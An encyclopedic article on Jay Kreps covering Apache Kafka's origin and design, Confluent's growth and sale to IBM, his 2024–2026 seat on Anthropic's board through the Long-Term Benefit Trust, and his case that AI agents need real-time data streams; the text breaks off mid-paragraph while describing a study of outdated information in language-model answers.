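# Jay Kreps: Anthropic's board and the data infrastructure behind AI

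## Jay Kreps, Apache Kafka and Confluent

Jay Kreps is a software engineer who created Apache Kafka at LinkedIn with two colleagues, Neha Narkhede and Jun Rao. Kafka is an open-source system that passes data between a company's computer systems as soon as the data is produced. In 2014 the three founded Confluent to sell software and services based on Kafka, and Kreps was still its chief executive when IBM completed its purchase of the company in March 2026. From May 2024 to May 2026 he also sat on the board of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, in a seat that a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic had the power to fill. His present position is unclear. Confluent's *Keynote* (2026), a video listing dated 19 May 2026, still gave his title as CEO. However, *Confluent Current 2026* (Millward, 2026) reported that by November Shaun Clowes, formerly Confluent's chief product officer,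 was general manager of Confluent and data at IBM.

Besides his seat on Anthropic's board, Kreps is known in AI for arguing that businesses need a way to deliver data to language models and AI agents before they can use them well. Language models are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and AI agents are language models that take actions through software tools to complete a task. Kreps has worked on data delivery since about 2008.

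### The problem at LinkedIn

Kreps joined LinkedIn in 2007, when it had fewer than a hundred employees, hoping to apply the machine learning he had studied. He worked on features such as suggestions of people a member might know. In a March 2026 interview with First Round Review, *What nobody tells engineers about becoming a CEO*, he recalled concluding that half the problem in such products was getting the data and working with it at scale in a live system.

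*The Log* (Kreps, 2013), an essay for other engineers, gives the fuller history. Around 2008, Kreps set out to move some of LinkedIn's recommendation features onto Hadoop, an open-source system for processing large data sets across many machines. The team budgeted a few weeks for getting data in and out and the rest of the time for prediction algorithms, but copying the data became one of the biggest parts of the job. Every new source needed its own configuration, and the pipelines failed often. Because "running fancy algorithms on bad data just produces more bad data", a failure in any pipeline left the Hadoop system largely useless.

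Demand for data also kept growing. When a member viewed a job advertisement, the data warehouse, the recommendation system, the security system that checked for scraping, and the employer's statistics page all needed a record of the view. If the job page had to send that record to each system directly, a page meant only to display a job would fill up with code for other teams' systems.

The number of direct connections between systems grows quickly. If each of a company's n systems must send data to every other, engineers have to build and maintain n(n − 1) connections. If every system instead writes to one shared log and reads from it, they need only 2n, one in and one out for each system. For ten systems, that is 90 connections against 20, and an eleventh would add 20 to the first total and 2 to the second. With three systems the totals are equal, and with two the log requires more connections.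 No real company reaches the maximum, because not every system needs data from every other. But LinkedIn had dozens of systems, and Kreps judged that connecting them in pairs would take an army of people and never be operable.

Some teams at LinkedIn owned the existing pipelines and did not want them replaced. Kreps told First Round Review that he moved the uses under his own control to Kafka straight away, but that moving the rest took nine months of talking.

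### How Kafka works

An event is a record that something happened at a given time, such as a payment, a click or a change of address. A log is an ordered list of events, with new ones added only at the end. Kreps meant a record that other programs can read. Programmers also use the word "log" for text files that list software errors, but those are mainly for people to read.

Kafka is a log spread over many machines. Programs called producers write events and send each one to a named stream called a topic, such as "address changes". A busy topic can outgrow a single machine, so Kafka divides it into partitions and distributes them among servers called brokers. Each partition is itself a log. The broker adds each event to the end of a partition, and the event's position there, called its offset, identifies it within that partition.

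Programs that read events from Kafka are called consumers. Each consumer requests events from a certain offset onward, at its own pace, and keeps track of how far it has read. *Kafka* (Kreps, Narkhede and Rao, 2011) describes the original design, in which the broker kept no record of which consumers had read which events. The broker therefore could not delete an event once every consumer had finished with it, and instead deleted events by age, typically after seven days. Until then, a consumer could go back to an earlier offset and read the same events again.

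Take a customer who moves house. The accounts system appends the new address to the topic, and Kafka uses the customer's number to pick the partition. All of that customer's changes then land in the same partition and keep their order, which matters if the customer corrects a typing mistake a minute later. (Kafka promises no order between partitions.) Say the event gets offset 5,001, and three systems read this partition:

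- The delivery system reads continuously. It has just finished event 5,000 and picks up the new address within seconds.
- The fraud-detection system went down for maintenance after event 4,900. When it comes back it reads the 101 events it missed, ending with the address change.
- The data warehouse, on which analysts run their reports, loads everything once a night and gets the address then.

The accounts system wrote the event once and needs no information about its readers, so it doesn't have to change when a fourth system starts reading. The offsets also show how current each copy is. Until the fraud system has passed 5,001, it holds the old address, and a program that needs the new one can check the fraud system's offset before relying on its answer.

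If the fraud team later finds a bug in how its program handles addresses, it can fix the program, set the offset back to 4,901 and process the events again. Kreps and colleagues acknowledged that rereading events broke the usual contract of a message queue, in which each message is used up once it is read, but many of LinkedIn's applications depended on being able to do it. However, if a consumer crashed before saving its position, its replacement could receive some events twice. Repeating an address change does no harm, but programs that handled payments had to check for duplicates themselves to avoid repeating a payment.

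### The 2011 test

The same paper compared Kafka's speed with that of two established open-source messaging systems, ActiveMQ and RabbitMQ. The engineers used two Linux machines connected by a one-gigabit link, each with eight 2 GHz cores, 16 GB of memory and six disks. One machine acted as the broker, the other as the producer or the consumer. A single producer sent 10 million messages of 200 bytes each. Kafka took in about 50,000 messages per second when the producer sent them one at a time and about 400,000 when it sent them in groups of 50. The rate for grouped messages was orders of magnitude higher than ActiveMQ's and at least twice RabbitMQ's. In the reading test, a single consumer retrieved 22,000 messages per second from Kafka, more than four times the rate of either rival.

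Kafka gained some of that lead by guaranteeing less. Its producer did not wait for the broker to confirm that a message had arrived, so nothing guaranteed that all 10 million did. Kafka also kept only one copy of each message at this stage, so permanent damage to a broker's storage would have destroyed whatever consumers had not yet read. Kreps and colleagues found no easy way to group messages in the rival systems, which therefore sent them one at a time. Kafka also made gains that did not depend on weaker guarantees: it added 9 bytes of overhead to each message, compared with ActiveMQ's 144, and did not keep a delivery record for each one. Kreps and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how much speed a specialised system could gain, not that the other two systems, which had more features, were inferior.

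Kafka's own developers ran these tests on two machines with software from 2011, and the figures now have only historical interest. LinkedIn's use of the system is better evidence that the design worked. Kafka carried close to a billion messages a day there in 2011 and, according to *The Log*, more than 60 billion two years later. By then it also kept copies of each partition on several brokers, so another could take over if one failed.

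### "The Log"

Kreps and his colleagues expected Kafka to be popular as soon as they released it as open source, but he told First Round Review that it got little use outside LinkedIn for about a year. An earlier project had been easy to explain because it was a database, which people already understood, but they had no word for what Kafka was. Kreps wrote the 2013 essay to explain it, and he credits the essay with much of Kafka's spread through Silicon Valley. He bases this on his impression of who was getting in touch, since he had no detailed measurements of use from those years.

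The essay's central claim is that the log is more fundamental than the table, the form in which most databases present their data. A table of bank balances holds the current state, while a log holds the deposits and withdrawals that produced it. If an account receives 100, pays out 30 and receives 50, the table shows 120. A program can work out from the log both the 120 and the balance of 70 before the last deposit, but it can't recover the deposits and withdrawals from the final table alone.

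The order of events matters because two copies of a program that start from the same state and read the same events in the same order will end in the same state, provided that nothing else influences them. Starting from zero, adding 1 and then doubling gives 2, but doubling first and then adding 1 gives 1. A shared log fixes the order, which keeps many machines in agreement. Databases had long used logs internally to recover from crashes and keep copies in step, and in the opening chapter of his 2014 O'Reilly book, *I Heart Logs*, Kreps wrote of the principle, "Nor is there anything new about this." He proposed taking the log out of the database and making it the central channel for all of an organisation's data, with every system subscribing to what it needs.

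*The Log* then turns to priorities, in an argument that Kreps's later case about AI builds on. He compared the use of data to a hierarchy of needs. Capturing all the relevant data reliably comes at the bottom, followed by systems to process it, then good data models with consistent meanings, and finally sophisticated analysis and prediction. In his experience, most organisations wanted to start at the top despite large gaps at the bottom. He also granted that a log is only plumbing, and that people still have to agree on formats and keep the data clean. He wanted the team that produces the data to do this, because a central warehouse team never keeps up with everyone else's changes.

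The essay also criticized batch processing, in which data is collected and processed at intervals, such as every night. Data streaming instead passes on and processes each event as it occurs. Kreps's example of a batch was the United States census. In 1790 it made sense to send people out on horseback periodically to count the population, but today one would wonder why the government does not keep a running record of births and deaths. He thought most batch processing was similarly left over from a time when data was collected on paper and sent by post. On this view, a nightly job reads a stream once a day, so a system built for streams can also do the work of a batch system.

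This has held up as an account of what is technically possible, but it was early as a forecast. *Streamhouse architecture*, an IBM guide (Varughese and Minhas, 2026), describes corporate data as having been split for more than a decade between streaming systems such as Kafka and warehouses fed by scheduled batches. IBM sells a product that joins the two, but its description still suggests that streaming has not made the split unnecessary, as it was meant to. Millward also reported an October 2026 survey of 635 IT and data decision-makers by the research firm IDC, in which only about 16 percent of organisations had extended real-time data movement to every workflow that required it. Plenty of work can wait until morning, and a nightly load is often good enough for it.

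### Confluent

After the essay, Kreps and his colleagues began to hear from media companies and banks that had the same problem as LinkedIn, sometimes a bigger version of it. They founded Confluent on 23 September 2014. LinkedIn offered to invest on condition that an outside investor help set the price, so they raised money for a company that did not yet have a name or a product. The venture capital firm Benchmark invested, and LinkedIn took a smaller share of the round.

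Kafka was free, and Kreps believed that the price of a purely open-source product falls to the cost of providing it, so Confluent had to charge for what it added. It first sold licensed software that customers ran on their own machines, and large banks, insurers and retailers were soon signing contracts worth more than $100,000 each.

Kreps recalls that about a year and a half in, the company also began work on a cloud service, in which Confluent would run Kafka for its customers. One reason was that Amazon's cloud division already had a similar service called Kinesis. In the 2013 essay, Kreps had welcomed Kinesis as a sign that the idea was sound. Once he had a company to run, he saw Kinesis as a rival that might take the whole opportunity.

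The first cloud version took more than a year to build, and it was poor. It was harder to sell than the software and earned less, and some of the biggest early customers left. Kreps told First Round Review that probably half the company thought the project was "the dumbest thing ever", and that some investors wondered why he was putting his energy into the worse of two businesses. He reasoned that Confluent had to offer a cloud service whether or not its staff thought they could manage one, because a large part of the market was going to move to the public cloud and customers there would not want to install licensed software. A small cloud team had made no progress because the engineers it depended on always had a paying software customer to attend to first. Kreps therefore put all the engineers on the cloud product and had them maintain the software, which brought in nearly all the money,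 in whatever time was left.

By Kreps's account, the bet paid off slowly, with no single turning point he could name. Founders whose similar bets failed give fewer interviews. Confluent's growth is easier to confirm. *My Confluent Chapter*, a former employee's memoir (Waehner, 2026), puts the staff at roughly 100 in 2017. The Wikipedia article *Confluent* gives a figure of 3,263 by the third quarter of 2025.

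Confluent went public on the Nasdaq in June 2021. Public investors understood databases and had made money from them, so Kreps pitched Confluent by comparison. He said that databases hold data at rest while Confluent handles data in motion, and that the market for data in motion could grow as large as the database market. In 2024, the last full year before IBM agreed to buy it, the company had revenue of $963 million and lost $345 million.

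## How the trust put Kreps on Anthropic's board, and his resignation in 2026

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who choose and oversee the chief executive. At Anthropic, shareholders elect only some of the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that put Kreps on the board, elects the others.

### Class T stock

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and the public purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of such a company, so directors have more reason to please them than anyone else. When Anthropic described the trust's design in 2023, it gave this as its reason for adding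 the trust. It expected AI to have large effects, good and bad, on people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain over those effects.

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that a company gains commercially by releasing the best model early, but the longer its researchers test a finished model, the more confident they can be that it is safe to release. He said Anthropic did not want to be "railroaded" into a launch it was unsure about.

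Anthropic therefore created a class of shares, Class T, which only the trust holds. These shares carry no economic rights, but they let the trust elect and remove a set number of directors, the Class T directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the original plan as Anthropic's outside counsel, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. The company chose the first five trustees. After that, the trustees would choose their own successors for one-year terms, after consulting Anthropic's directors and CEO.

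A Class T director has one vote, like any other director. The trust can remove a director it has elected, but Anthropic's account gives it no power to tell that director how to vote. Anthropic did not expect the trust to get involved in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Its example of a proper concern was whether the company's leaders had enough incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market. The trust can act on such a concern by choosing directors who share it, but they would need a majority of the board to prevail. The trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions and can request information, though the company may withhold some, such as confidential customer data.

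A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, an arrangement Morley and colleagues described as a failsafe. Neither they nor Anthropic published how large the supermajority had to be.

### The appointment

Anthropic announced on 29 May 2024 that the trust had appointed Kreps to the company's board. It gave mostly commercial reasons. His experience building and scaling technology companies would help as Anthropic grew, and his knowledge of data infrastructure and open-source software would help it build products for enterprise customers. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised his experience leading fast-growing teams and said he was committed to responsible AI. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, expected Kreps to guide Anthropic through its coming growth while upholding its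 commitment to safe and trustworthy systems.

Kreps's own statement also covered both business and safety. He praised Anthropic's language model, its "groundbreaking safety research" and the people it had hired, and said its human-centred approach matched his values. He looked forward to helping the company and the trust expand the business, develop AI that enterprises could trust, and "raise the bar for responsible deployment practices". He named no particular risk and took no position on regulation. Nobody quoted in the announcement credited him with earlier work on AI safety.

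In the same announcement, Anthropic said that Luke Muehlhauser was "separately" leaving the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. That left four directors, so Kreps, the trust's director, had one vote in four. The others were CEO Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

### The critics of 2024

Two days before the announcement, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the public could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. A supermajority of shareholders, of unknown size, could rewrite the trust's powers, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold much of the stock. Even if shareholders never used this power, the threat of it could deter the trustees from opposing them. The news site Vox had reported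 that the trust would elect a director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic had not said whether it had.

After the news about Kreps, one commenter on the post was about 75 percent confident that Anthropic had missed its schedule and had timed the announcement to save face, but guessed that the appointment itself had been in preparation for some time. Others thought the timing was a coincidence, a result of questions inside Anthropic, or a way to get the news out before TIME published its articles on the company. They were all guessing from the dates. Anthropic's announcement did not mention the 2023 plan or explain the timing, and Shah's statement was only about Kreps's merits.

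The evidence that the appointment was late is stronger than the evidence that Anthropic was answering its critics. Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a June 2024 reading of the company's charter, put the planned election in September 2023, eight months before Anthropic named Kreps. The trust may have elected him earlier and the company may have been slow to announce it. The post criticizing Anthropic could have hastened the announcement, but it is unlikely to have caused the appointment, because two days is very little time to recruit the chief executive of a listed company to a board.

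The charter also suggests that Kreps was the first director the trust chose. Anthropic did not say so, but the trust could fill only one seat before July 2024, and there is no sign that anyone held that seat before him.

The trust was short of members by then. Two of its five original trustees had left, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation in December 2023 and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, in April 2024. Stein-Perlman regarded them as the trust's two experts on AI safety, and worried that it had not replaced them while it was appointing people from outside the field to the board.

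The June post answered part of the complaint about secrecy, because the charter stated how many votes were needed to change the trust's rights. The rights could be changed in two ways. Until November 2025, the first required majorities of three separate groups of stock: the founders' voting shares, the shares from the company's first main funding round, and the other voting preferred shares. The second required 75 percent of all votes, excluding the trust's own. From November 2025, the first required 75 percent of the founders' shares and 75 percent of the other preferred shares, and the second required 85 percent of all votes.

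At least 75 percent of the board also had to agree. On a board of five that means four votes, so Kreps alone could not have protected the trust, but two Class T directors voting together could have. After looking further into who held the shares, Stein-Perlman tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". But Anthropic still had not published the trust agreement, and Stein-Perlman kept asking it to.

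### The count of seats

The charter gave the trust a second seat in July 2024. A third was due on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Stein-Perlman dates the third seat to November 2024, so the board must have determined this around March of that year. From November 2024 the trust was entitled to elect three of the five directors, a majority.

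The trust took about 17 months to appoint a majority of the board after gaining the right to do so. It chose Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, as its second director, and then Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who had also been deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority.

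Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but it must have been the trust. The board had seven members in April 2026, so the trust's majority required four appointees. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were three of them. The Amodeis held seats filled by the common shareholders, and Razavi held one filled by investors with preferred shares, which leaves Liddell as the fourth.

| Change on the board | Sitting directors | Elected by the trust |
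|---|---|---|
| Kreps joins and Muehlhauser leaves, May 2024 | 4 | 1 |
| Hastings joins | 5 | 2 |
| Liddell joins | 6 | 3 |
| Narasimhan joins, April 2026 | 7 | 4 |
| Kreps resigns, May 2026 | 6 | 3 |

The trust's majority among the sitting directors thus lasted only until the following month.

### The resignation

Kreps announced on LinkedIn in May 2026 that he had stepped down after two years. On the discussion site LessWrong, loops (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Kreps had "presumably" left because of a conflict of interest, but did not say what the conflict was or offer evidence for one.

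IBM completed its purchase of Confluent in March. This could have created a conflict of interest, because IBM and Anthropic both sell AI products to businesses. However, Kreps did not leave as soon as the sale closed, since Anthropic still listed him as a director in April. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June. Directors often leave or join before a listing, and the dates fit that explanation about as well as they fit a conflict over IBM. When Anthropic announced his appointment in 2024, it did not mention any business with Confluent.

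Kreps's departure mattered beyond the loss of one vote because it left six directors, who can tie. By loops's reading of the charter, the CEO breaks a tie, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Suppose Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan want to delay a model for further testing, while the Amodeis and Razavi want to release it. The vote is 3–3, Dario Amodei breaks the tie, and the release goes ahead. If a fourth Class T director had also voted for delay, the board would have delayed the release by 4–3.

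This is the extreme case. Class T directors don't have to vote as a group, and the Amodeis might well be the ones asking for more tests. The trust could also restore its majority at any time by electing someone to the empty seat.

The trust had not filled Kreps's seat by 7 October, more than four months after he left, and loops urged it to act. Anthropic's *Announcements* page listed no new director between 26 October, when the company publicly filed its share prospectus, and 10 November. It is unclear whether the trust has filled the seat since then.

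### The founders' share

Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), stated that once the public could buy shares, the trust would generally keep its power to elect and remove the Class T directors, who would "constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board. "Authorized" refers to the total number of seats, filled or empty, so the trust's four of seven seats still counted as a majority when Kreps's departure left one of them vacant.

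Just before the offering, Anthropic was to issue a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share has no economic rights, but it carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of every director outside Class T. On a board of seven, the founders would therefore decide three seats and the trust four.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, kept these terms. The shares began trading on Nasdaq that week, and the offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Some critics had already objected that the founders' votes and the trust together would leave public shareholders little say in the company's direction, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs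 to the trust*.

In early October, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders overrule the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The prospectus introduced Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders, with votes only on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the full filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also expected the founders to run the company largely as they wish for as long as enough of them stay. On that reading, outside investors threaten the trust less than Stein-Perlman feared in 2024, and the people who run Anthropic threaten it more.

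### The trust's choice of people

Mowshowitz also judged that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A governance body would look for able, independent directors to oversee management, while one concerned mainly with safety would look for people who understand how advanced AI could go wrong and would be ready to hold back a profitable model.

The appointments partly support this view. Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan had all been senior executives of large companies, and none had made a career in AI safety. The trustees have changed in the same direction. Of the original five, only Shah was still serving in October 2026. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat had been empty since August,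 when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust for an executive post at Anthropic.

Anthropic (2026), by contrast, said when Bernanke was appointed in July that the trust provides a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Shah has said that the trust's role is to appoint directors who will responsibly balance the commitment to stockholders with the public benefit mission. Daniela Amodei based her case for Narasimhan on his record of bringing more than 35 new medicines through development and approval. Regulators in that industry can refuse a product they consider unsafe, so his experience is relevant to deciding whether to release an AI model, and a director can ask whether the tests were good enough without being an AI researcher.

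Kreps's appointment is harder to defend on those grounds, because the announcement mainly cited his knowledge of growth, data and enterprise customers. But the announcement is weak evidence of how he behaved as a director. Companies write such announcements partly for customers and investors, and Anthropic does not publish how its directors vote.

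## Why Kreps says generative AI needs real-time data

While on Anthropic's board, Kreps told Confluent's customers and investors that a business needs to give a good language model its own data, and that the data must be current. Generative AI gave him a new reason to recommend the data streams he had promoted since 2013.

### The argument from 2023 to 2025

In September 2023 Confluent launched a campaign called "Data Streaming for AI". Kreps said then that AI applications need data streams to be accurate and to have up-to-date context (the information a program gives a model along with a question). At first the campaign consisted largely of partnerships, and Confluent's *Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) lists makers of vector databases, cloud providers and consultancies among the partners.

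On 7 May 2024, three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment, Kreps told investors that companies were settling on retrieval-augmented generation (Insider Monkey, *Confluent, Inc. (NASDAQ:CFLT) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024). In this method, a program looks up relevant documents or records and gives them to the language model with the question. Kreps said the method avoids made-up answers and lets a company control who sees which data, and that streams could supply the data.

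In a conference keynote that September, Kreps put the argument more plainly, comparing ChatGPT to "a well-informed friend who reads a lot of Wikipedia", as Yeamans (2024) reported in *Data Streaming's Importance in AI Applications*. Such a friend is useful, but knows nothing about your business and could not take on an important job there. A bank customer who asks a chatbot for a balance wants today's figure, not the one from months ago.

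Kreps made his fullest statement in October 2025, on the call transcribed in MarketBeat's *Confluent Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025). He said that the quality of an AI system depends on the model and on the data it can use. A few laboratories improve the models, and any company can benefit by switching to a newer one, but each company has to put its own data in order. He thought demonstrations often succeed because someone can prepare a data set for them by hand, once, while a system in daily use needs data that stays current.

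Two days later, at Confluent's conference in New Orleans, he called batch processing "a complete non-starter" for systems that make decisions in real time, according to Confluent's *Context-Driven AI Reigned Supreme at Current New Orleans*. Techzine's *Confluent crowns the new AI kingmaker, real-time data in context* (2025) quotes him as comparing this to crossing a dangerous street using a photo of where the cars were yesterday.

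By this time he was talking less about chatbots and more about agents. RTInsights' *Current 2025* (2025) reports his view that being "data-driven" had come to mean acting on data as well as learning from it. This makes outdated data more harmful. An analyst who reads an old figure in a report may notice the mistake in time, but an agent using the same figure may pay a refund twice before anyone notices.

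The argument as a whole has five steps:

1. A general model does not know a company's current facts.
2. Those facts lie scattered across many systems.
3. A program therefore has to supply them when someone asks a question.
4. Copies refreshed in batches are out of date some of the time.
5. A stream should therefore keep the copies current.

A model's training ends before people use it, and public text does not include a customer's latest order. Companies' data is also scattered, as LinkedIn's was in 2008. The practical answer to both problems is to give the model facts when someone asks a question. Retraining a model every time a balance changed would be far too slow, and a model that had learned every customer's balance might reveal one to the wrong person.

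Batch copies inevitably go out of date, and how much that matters depends on how often the facts change. The last step in Kreps's argument, the only one about architecture, doesn't follow from the rest, because a company could instead run its batches more often or let the model query the original system.

### From a changed record to an answer

As an illustration, suppose an online shop refunds a customer £40, and an hour later the customer asks the shop's chatbot whether the refund has gone through. In the kind of pipeline Kreps recommends, the news travels in six stages, and each can fail:

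1. **The source changes.** The payments system records the refund. If a clerk typed £14, the pipeline will deliver the wrong amount very quickly.
2. **An event enters the log.** Software watches the payments database and writes each change to Kafka, which Varughese and Minhas describe as a way to capture changes without rewriting the source system. If this software stops, no events arrive, and to the programs downstream that can look like a quiet afternoon.
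3. **A stream processor joins and cleans the data.** A program such as Apache Flink, an open-source system for processing streams, matches the refund to the order and the customer. If the refund arrives before the order it belongs to, a badly written program may discard it.
4. **A table or index changes.** The order's row now shows the refund. For text such as help pages, a program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a vector database finds the passages closest in meaning to a question. If the program adds a new version of a page without deleting the old one, the database holds both.
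5. **Retrieval fetches the record.** The chatbot looks up the order and passes the result to the model. It may pick the wrong order, or another customer's.
6. **The model answers.** It can still misread a correct record.

Streaming shortens the delay between the first stage and the fourth, but it doesn't fix a wrong amount, a bad lookup or a misreading, so Kreps's claim that retrieval avoids made-up answers was too strong. A table can also be out of date even if the log is fast. AutoMQ, another streaming vendor, advises companies to check separately whether events reach Kafka on time, whether programs are reading them, and whether the results are available to query.

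Kreps also favored streams because they help developers test AI agents. He told investors on the October 2025 call that developers can test ordinary software with fake data, but have to try a customer-support agent on real customers' questions and records. With a stream, they can run the agent on past events, measure how well it does, and then run it on live ones. A query to the payments system returns only the present state, so it can't show what the agent would have seen last Tuesday. A company could keep that history in a data warehouse instead, but it would then have to keep the test system consistent with the live one.

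### How often a copy is out of date

Suppose that a fact changes at random, at an average rate r, and that a program refreshes a copy of it every T. If the last refresh was a time a ago, the chance that the fact has not changed since is e^(−ra). At a random moment, a is equally likely to be anything between 0 and T. Averaging over that range gives the chance that the copy is out of date:

1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

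If a fact changes once a day on average and the data is refreshed nightly, rT is 1 and the chance is about 37 percent. Refreshing every minute lowers it to about 0.03 percent. The table applies the formula to three facts, with rates of change invented for illustration.

| Fact and average time between changes | Nightly refresh | Hourly refresh | Refresh every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight status on a disrupted day, 30 minutes | 98% | 57% | 1.6% |
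| Order record, one day | 37% | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| Returns policy, one year | 0.14% | 0.006% | 0.0001% |

Kreps is right that a nightly batch is useless for the flight, and even an hourly one is wrong more often than not. But the nightly copy of the returns policy is out of date for about half a day a year, and few shops would pay for a stream to avoid that. By Yeamans's account, Kreps conceded in 2024 that static information can help with basic questions like those companies answer on a help page. His "non-starter" remark in 2025 was about real-time decisions, which many questions to a company's chatbot do not involve.

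The order record is the harder case. Refreshing it every hour instead of every night removes most of the errors without streaming. Whether the remaining 2 percent matters depends on what the system does with the answer. Kreps told investors that the gap between a system working 99 percent of the time and 99.99 percent of the time is "a really big deal" for customers. If a model relies only on the copy, and an outdated record always leads to a wrong answer, an hourly refresh limits accuracy to about 98 percent, however capable the model is. To allow 99.99 percent, the refresh would have to run about every 17 seconds, and at that rate a stream is the natural choice.

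The formula probably understates the problem because it assumes that people ask at random moments. In practice, a change often prompts the question. Passengers check a flight when they hear of a delay, and customers look for a refund on the day they expect it. But a stream keeps its advantage only while it works. If it stalls for six hours, a record that changes once a day has a 22 percent chance of being out of date by the end, and people may trust that record more than a nightly copy because they believe it is live.

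### The Real-Time Context Engine

Confluent applied the argument in a product called the Real-Time Context Engine, which supplies AI agents with current business data from streams. Confluent (2025) announced it on 29 October 2025 as an early version for selected users, and Techzine reported its general release after IBM bought the company.

The engine uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI applications to data and tools. MCP could have weakened Kreps's case, since it makes it easier for an agent to query a company's systems without a stream. Confluent argued in its announcement that MCP solves only part of the problem, because the data behind the connection is often raw, fragmented and inconsistent.

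An engineer switches the engine on for a Kafka topic. According to Confluent's documentation, the cloud service then copies the topic into a table designed for fast lookups and keeps adding new events. The agent has tools to list the topics, see their fields and query the data, and never deals with Kafka itself. In Confluent's demonstration, a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which driver in a delivery fleet is on an active route and whether any fragile packages are in transit. Claude Code finds the right topics and queries them.

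The table suits questions such as "What is the status of order 4521?" better than long historical analysis, for which Confluent recommends other kinds of query. It can also return events already deleted from the topic. So far it runs only on Amazon's cloud, in some regions, and only for topics with a formal description of their fields. Confluent notes that an agent that sends too many requests gets an error instead of data, so the application needs a way to handle failed requests.

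According to Confluent, engineers must configure the topic for the table to keep only the newest record for each key, such as an order number. With Kafka's default setting, the table adds new records without replacing old ones. An agent that looks up the refunded order could then receive both "paid" and "refunded", and would have to work out which is later.

Confluent's product page, *Real-Time Context Engine*, advertises cleaned and structured data, but someone still has to write the programs that join and clean it. *The Log* made the same point about data infrastructure twelve years earlier. The blog post *The Real Reason IBM Acquired Confluent for $11bn*, by the chief executive of the data company Orchestra, describes the product as Kafka feeds, summaries made with Flink, a fast store, an MCP connection and a new category name. The post still calls it "a genuine and useful innovation".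 It is much more critical of Confluent's earlier AI marketing, which encouraged developers to call a language model for every event in a stream. That would be slow and expensive, and an agent usually needs a current summary when it acts.

### Why not query the source?

Kreps's example of a bank balance is a weak case for a stream. The bank's account system already holds the current figure, so a chatbot can look it up there. For one fact in one system, a direct lookup is simpler than maintaining a copy.

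Kreps answered this objection on the October 2025 call. He said AI applications "can't be spelunking around in production databases". That would be expensive, he said, and it would overload systems the business depends on and risk showing data to the wrong user. He added that the source data is usually too messy and too specific to one application to give good results.

The point about load is sound for an agent that searches widely, since it may run dozens of large queries to answer one question. It is weaker for a lookup by account number, which the bank's systems already handle whenever a customer opens the app. The point about messy data was stronger in 2025 than it will be as models improve, because a more capable model can make sense of a confusing database, but its large queries will still put load on that database.

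Kreps's argument is strongest when an answer depends on several systems. If a customer asks why a parcel is late, the agent may have to query the order, payment, warehouse and courier systems, wait for the slowest, and decide what to do if two of them give conflicting information. A stream processor can join the data from all four once, in advance, so that every agent that needs the result can use it.

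Access control helps Kreps's case less than he suggested, because a stream copies data into another place that the company also has to protect. In Confluent's *Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), Kreps himself had said that questions of control arise precisely when data moves between systems, to explain why customers would buy Confluent's tools for managing access. Even with those tools, the engine's rules for large queries let any account that can read a topic download the results of other accounts' queries on it. A customer-service chatbot needs a much tighter limit, with access only to the records of the person it is talking to.

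A company can also use both methods. An agent might read the joined copy to understand the late parcel, then check the payments system before it sends any money. The check is needed because another agent could have just made the same payment, and even a copy that is one second behind might not show it.

### What outdated data does to answers

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much outdated information harms language models' answers, independently of any streaming vendor. They compared monthly versions of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find facts that had changed, and produced 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and at least one outdated answer. They then tested three openly available language models on 10,000 of the questions. They gave the models the date, along with the time of each document's last change, and instructed them to prefer the newest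 information. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0, and a wrong or misleading answer −1.

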